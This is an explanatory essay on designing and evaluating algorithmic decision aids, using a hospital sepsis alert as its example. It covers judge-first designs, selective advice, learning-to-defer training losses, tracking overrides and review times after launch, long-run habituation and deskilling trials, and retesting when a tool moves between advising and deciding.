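A doctor who records her own view before she sees the score can't anchor on it, and the hospital has a record of her unaided view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs of this kind in an online experiment with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the software's advice, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a hospital that adopts one should expect complaints from staff.

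Recording a judgment first can also make the advice useless. In Douglas County, caseworkers looked at the score only after reaching an initial view, and the score changed almost no decisions. If the caseworkers were right, that is fine, but the county then has little reason to pay for the tool.

The sepsis alert also has a practical difficulty, because the alert brings the doctor to the bedside. The hospital could have the nurse's screen show only that the patient needs a check. The doctor would then examine the patient and enter her own estimate before seeing the software's estimate and the readings behind it.

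#### Advice only where it helps

A tool can also withhold its advice where that advice would do harm. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model this in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024). In their model, a recommendation changes a decision only if the person would have decided differently without it and follows it when she sees it. So the designer needs to know whether the person or the recommendation tends to be right in those cases.

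Suppose doctors alone are right about 85% of medical patients and 90% of patients recovering from surgery. The software is right about 90% of the medical patients but only 70% of the surgical ones, whose inflammation can look like infection, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. When the doctor and the software disagree, the doctor accepts the software's answer half the time.

| Per 100 patients | Medical | Surgical |
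|---|---|---|
| Doctor and software disagree | 22 | 34 |
| Software is right when they disagree | 13.5 | 7 |
| Change in the doctor's errors if she sees the advice | 2.5 fewer | 10 more |

Showing the advice for everyone adds 7.5 errors per 200 patients, while showing it only for medical patients removes 2.5. The screen should display "no advice for surgical patients", or a doctor may take the lack of advice to mean that the patient is well.

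McLaughlin and Spiess tried their approach on an online task that simulated hiring, and argue that it can explain why some recommendation algorithms helped people more than others. This supports the idea, but a hospital ward is a harder setting because the hospital would need to know how its doctors decide without advice, and that can change as they gain experience with the software.

#### Learning to defer

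A third design builds on rejection learning, in which the software passes a case to a person whenever it is unsure. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed learning to defer, which also trains the software to account for the person's likely mistakes.

For each past case, let *y* be the true answer, *m* the software's answer and *h* the person's. Let *s* be 1 if the software passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. A loss ℓ measures how bad a wrong answer is, and γ is the cost of taking up the person's time. Training looks for the predictions and the rule for *s* that make this total as small as possible over all past cases:

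(1 − *s*) · ℓ(*y*, *m*) + *s* · [ℓ(*y*, *h*) + γ]

The total loss includes the software's mistakes on the cases it keeps, and the person's mistakes plus a penalty γ for her time on the cases it passes on. The software should therefore pass on a case when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus γ.

Suppose every error has a loss of 1 and γ is 0.05. If the software is wrong about 30% of surgical patients and doctors are wrong about 10%, the software should pass these patients to doctors, since 0.30 is more than 0.10 + 0.05. If it is wrong about 30% of patients with kidney disease and doctors are wrong about 35%, it should decide these cases itself, since 0.30 is less than 0.35 + 0.05. Rejection learning would treat both groups alike because the software is equally unsure about them.

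Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a system efficiently. They treat "pass it on" as one more answer the software can give, alongside "sepsis" and "no sepsis". The software assigns a probability *p* to each possible answer, and training minimises

−log *p*(*y*) − [*h* = *y*] · log *p*(pass)

where the bracket is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the software for putting probability on the true answer, and the second rewards it for passing on cases that the person gets right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this also minimises the errors of the software and the person together.

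Madras and colleagues found that their method could make the whole system more accurate and less biased, even when the person was inconsistent or biased. But the people in their experiments were simulated and had fixed habits. A real doctor who sees only the difficult patients may tire, become worse at judging ordinary ones, or guess why the software passed a case to her. Training the software also requires a record of what people decided on the same kinds of cases without it.

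A hospital that adopts this design has to change its statement of the software's role, because the software now decides the cases it doesn't pass to a doctor. For sepsis, this would mean that no doctor checks some of the patients the software flags. The hospital would have to test how the software performs without a doctor on those patients, and it couldn't call the whole arrangement advisory.

### Checking the role after launch

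The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to publish how often staff override a tool and why. That is a good start, but the rate can't show whether the tool is really advising. Suppose three wards each get 100 sepsis alerts, 40 of them correct:

| | Ward 1 | Ward 2 | Ward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that doctors dismissed | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Dismissed patients who had sepsis | 2 | 24 | 0 |
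| Patients treated needlessly | 2 | 24 | 50 |

Wards 1 and 2 have the same high override rate, but the doctors in ward 1 are examining patients carefully, while ward 2's results are what its doctors would get by tossing a weighted coin. A high rate can also mean that staff aren't looking at the tool. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored software's suggestions about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker.

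Ward 3's doctors missed no patients with sepsis, though their review might look nominal. Compared with ward 1, they treated 48 more patients needlessly and caught two more with sepsis. Ward 3's result is better if a missed case is more than 24 times as bad as a needless treatment, as many doctors might think. The same 10% rate would be ideal if 90 of the 100 alerts were correct.

So the hospital has to find out which overrides were right. A few weeks later, reviewers who can't see the alerts could read the records of a random sample of patients and judge who had sepsis. The sample should include patients whose alerts doctors accepted, because recovery after antibiotics doesn't prove that a patient had sepsis. It should also include patients the software never flagged, or the hospital won't know how many cases the software missed.

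The hospital should compare the outcomes of dismissed alerts between groups of patients. Suppose the tool raises equal numbers of alerts for men and women, doctors dismiss 60 a month for each group, and 3% of those men and 12% of those women turn out to have sepsis. The override rates are identical, but the women whose alerts are dismissed are four times as likely to go untreated by mistake. In one month that is about two men and seven women, which could be chance, but over a year it is about 22 men and 86 women, which is very unlikely to be chance.

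Time per case is easier to collect. The software can log how long each doctor takes between opening an alert and deciding. A short time doesn't prove carelessness, since some patients are plainly well. But if the typical time falls from 15 minutes to three as the number of alerts rises, the hospital's statement about time is no longer true, and reviewers should look at the fast decisions first.

Test cases with known errors show more directly whether doctors can catch the software's mistakes. Nystrom criticises manufacturers for testing tools on scenarios that make them look effective, and argues that simulations should reveal when, how and where a tool could fail. The hospital could give its doctors 20 simulated patients with wrong alerts, mixed in with others with correct alerts. If they catch 12 of the 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the hospital would need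 to repeat the test several times before comparing wards. Doctors who know they are in a simulation will probably also be more careful than usual.

### Why one study isn't enough

Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer who advises Massachusetts police chiefs, warned a conference in 2026 about software that drafts police reports. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* gives his example of an officer who checks the first few drafts against the recordings, finds dozens of them accurate, and eventually signs without reading closely. This is a prediction, not data, but if he is right, a study of the officer's first week would give a false picture of how closely she reads drafts in her second year.

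Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They define four effects to measure. Suppose the hospital's doctors make the right decision 70% of the time if they have never had the alert, 76% the first time they have it, 68% after a year with it, and 66% if the hospital then switches it off.

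| Effect | What it compares | Size in points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | +6 |
| Habituation | A year of use with first use | −8 |
| Global | A year of use with no use | −2 |
| Skilling | Losing the alert after a year with never having had it | −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A study in the first week would measure a gain of six points, but the hospital would end up with a loss of two.

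A longer study can also mislead if it randomises patients. Suppose the software randomly shows the alert for half of each doctor's patients, so every doctor gets half the usual exposure. If that has half the usual effect, a doctor is right 72% of the time with the alert and 68% without it, and the trial finds a gain of four points. This compares a doctor who has partly got used to the alert with the same doctor who has partly lost her skill, while the hospital wants to compare full use with no use.

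In Wang and Baiocchi's mathematical examples, this kind of trial understates the software's benefit when doctors gradually learn which alerts to trust, or when they simply agree more and more with software that is usually right. It overstates the benefit when doctors gradually learn to ignore the software because of its wrong alerts.

The Dane County trial of bail decisions randomised cases in this way, with one judge. Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the score in earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions and found no evidence that it did. But Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai's team acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

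Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising doctors in what they call a stepped double wedge design. Some doctors always have the alert, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. At any point, the researchers can compare long-term users, new users, doctors who have just lost the alert, and doctors who never had it.

The results could also suggest a remedy. If the alert does harm at first but helps later, doctors should practise with it before using it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, the hospital could offer refresher training or show the advice more selectively. It should also interview the doctors, because a benefit can fade when they trust the software too much or when they start ignoring it.

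The design needs many doctors to estimate the global effect better than randomising patients does. In simulations where doctors came to agree with the software more over time, it needed more than about 175 doctors when the change in behaviour was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. A single hospital can't run such a trial, though a group of hospitals might. If doctors on a ward influence each other, researchers would have to randomise whole wards or hospitals. The method also assumes that the software stays the same throughout the trial, which is often untrue of products built on language models.

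A hospital that can't do any of this could still keep the alert off a few randomly chosen wards for the first year, and repeat its test with wrong alerts at one month and at twelve months. Randomising wards to always or never have the alert measures the global effect more efficiently, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation.

### When a change of role needs a new test

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a full new assessment when a system changes significantly, when an agency puts it to a new use, or when performance problems or new concerns about rights appear. A change from advising to deciding, or back, should count as a new use even if the software stays the same.

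Suppose the hospital wants the software to order antibiotics by itself whenever its estimate is above 90%. Records from the advisory period show how often such alerts were right, but not what happens when no doctor is there to notice a drug allergy. The hospital could first have doctors keep deciding while the software only logs the orders it would have placed. The orders doctors would have refused, and their reasons, are evidence of what automation would lose. This trial has to be long enough to catch rare errors, and Utah's review of prescription renewals was too short for that.

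Returning a decision from a tool to a person also needs a test, because the person may be out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. On examinations without AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in about 28% of patients before their clinics introduced the software and about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too, and Wang and Baiocchi consider the evidence on lost skills to be at an early stage. Even so, a hospital that returns a decision to its doctors should test how well they make it now and give them time to practise.

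A tool's role can change without anyone announcing it. The vendor lowers the threshold and the number of alerts doubles. A manager sets a target for how often doctors should follow the alert. The hospital cuts a night shift, and a doctor who had 15 minutes for each patient now has four. The target and the staffing cut could leave the software's accuracy on past records unchanged, in which case a test of the software alone would not detect them.

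The hospital can prepare for this by setting limits in the intended-use statement. It might write that if the typical review falls below five minutes, or doctors catch fewer than half of the wrong alerts in simulations, it will stop calling the alert advisory until it has fixed the problem. It should also name the person who checks those figures and has the authority to switch the alert off. Moving the threshold would require a new test, because the 200 alerts, the 50 hours and the one-in-three miss rate all depend on it, but correcting a label on the screen wouldn't.
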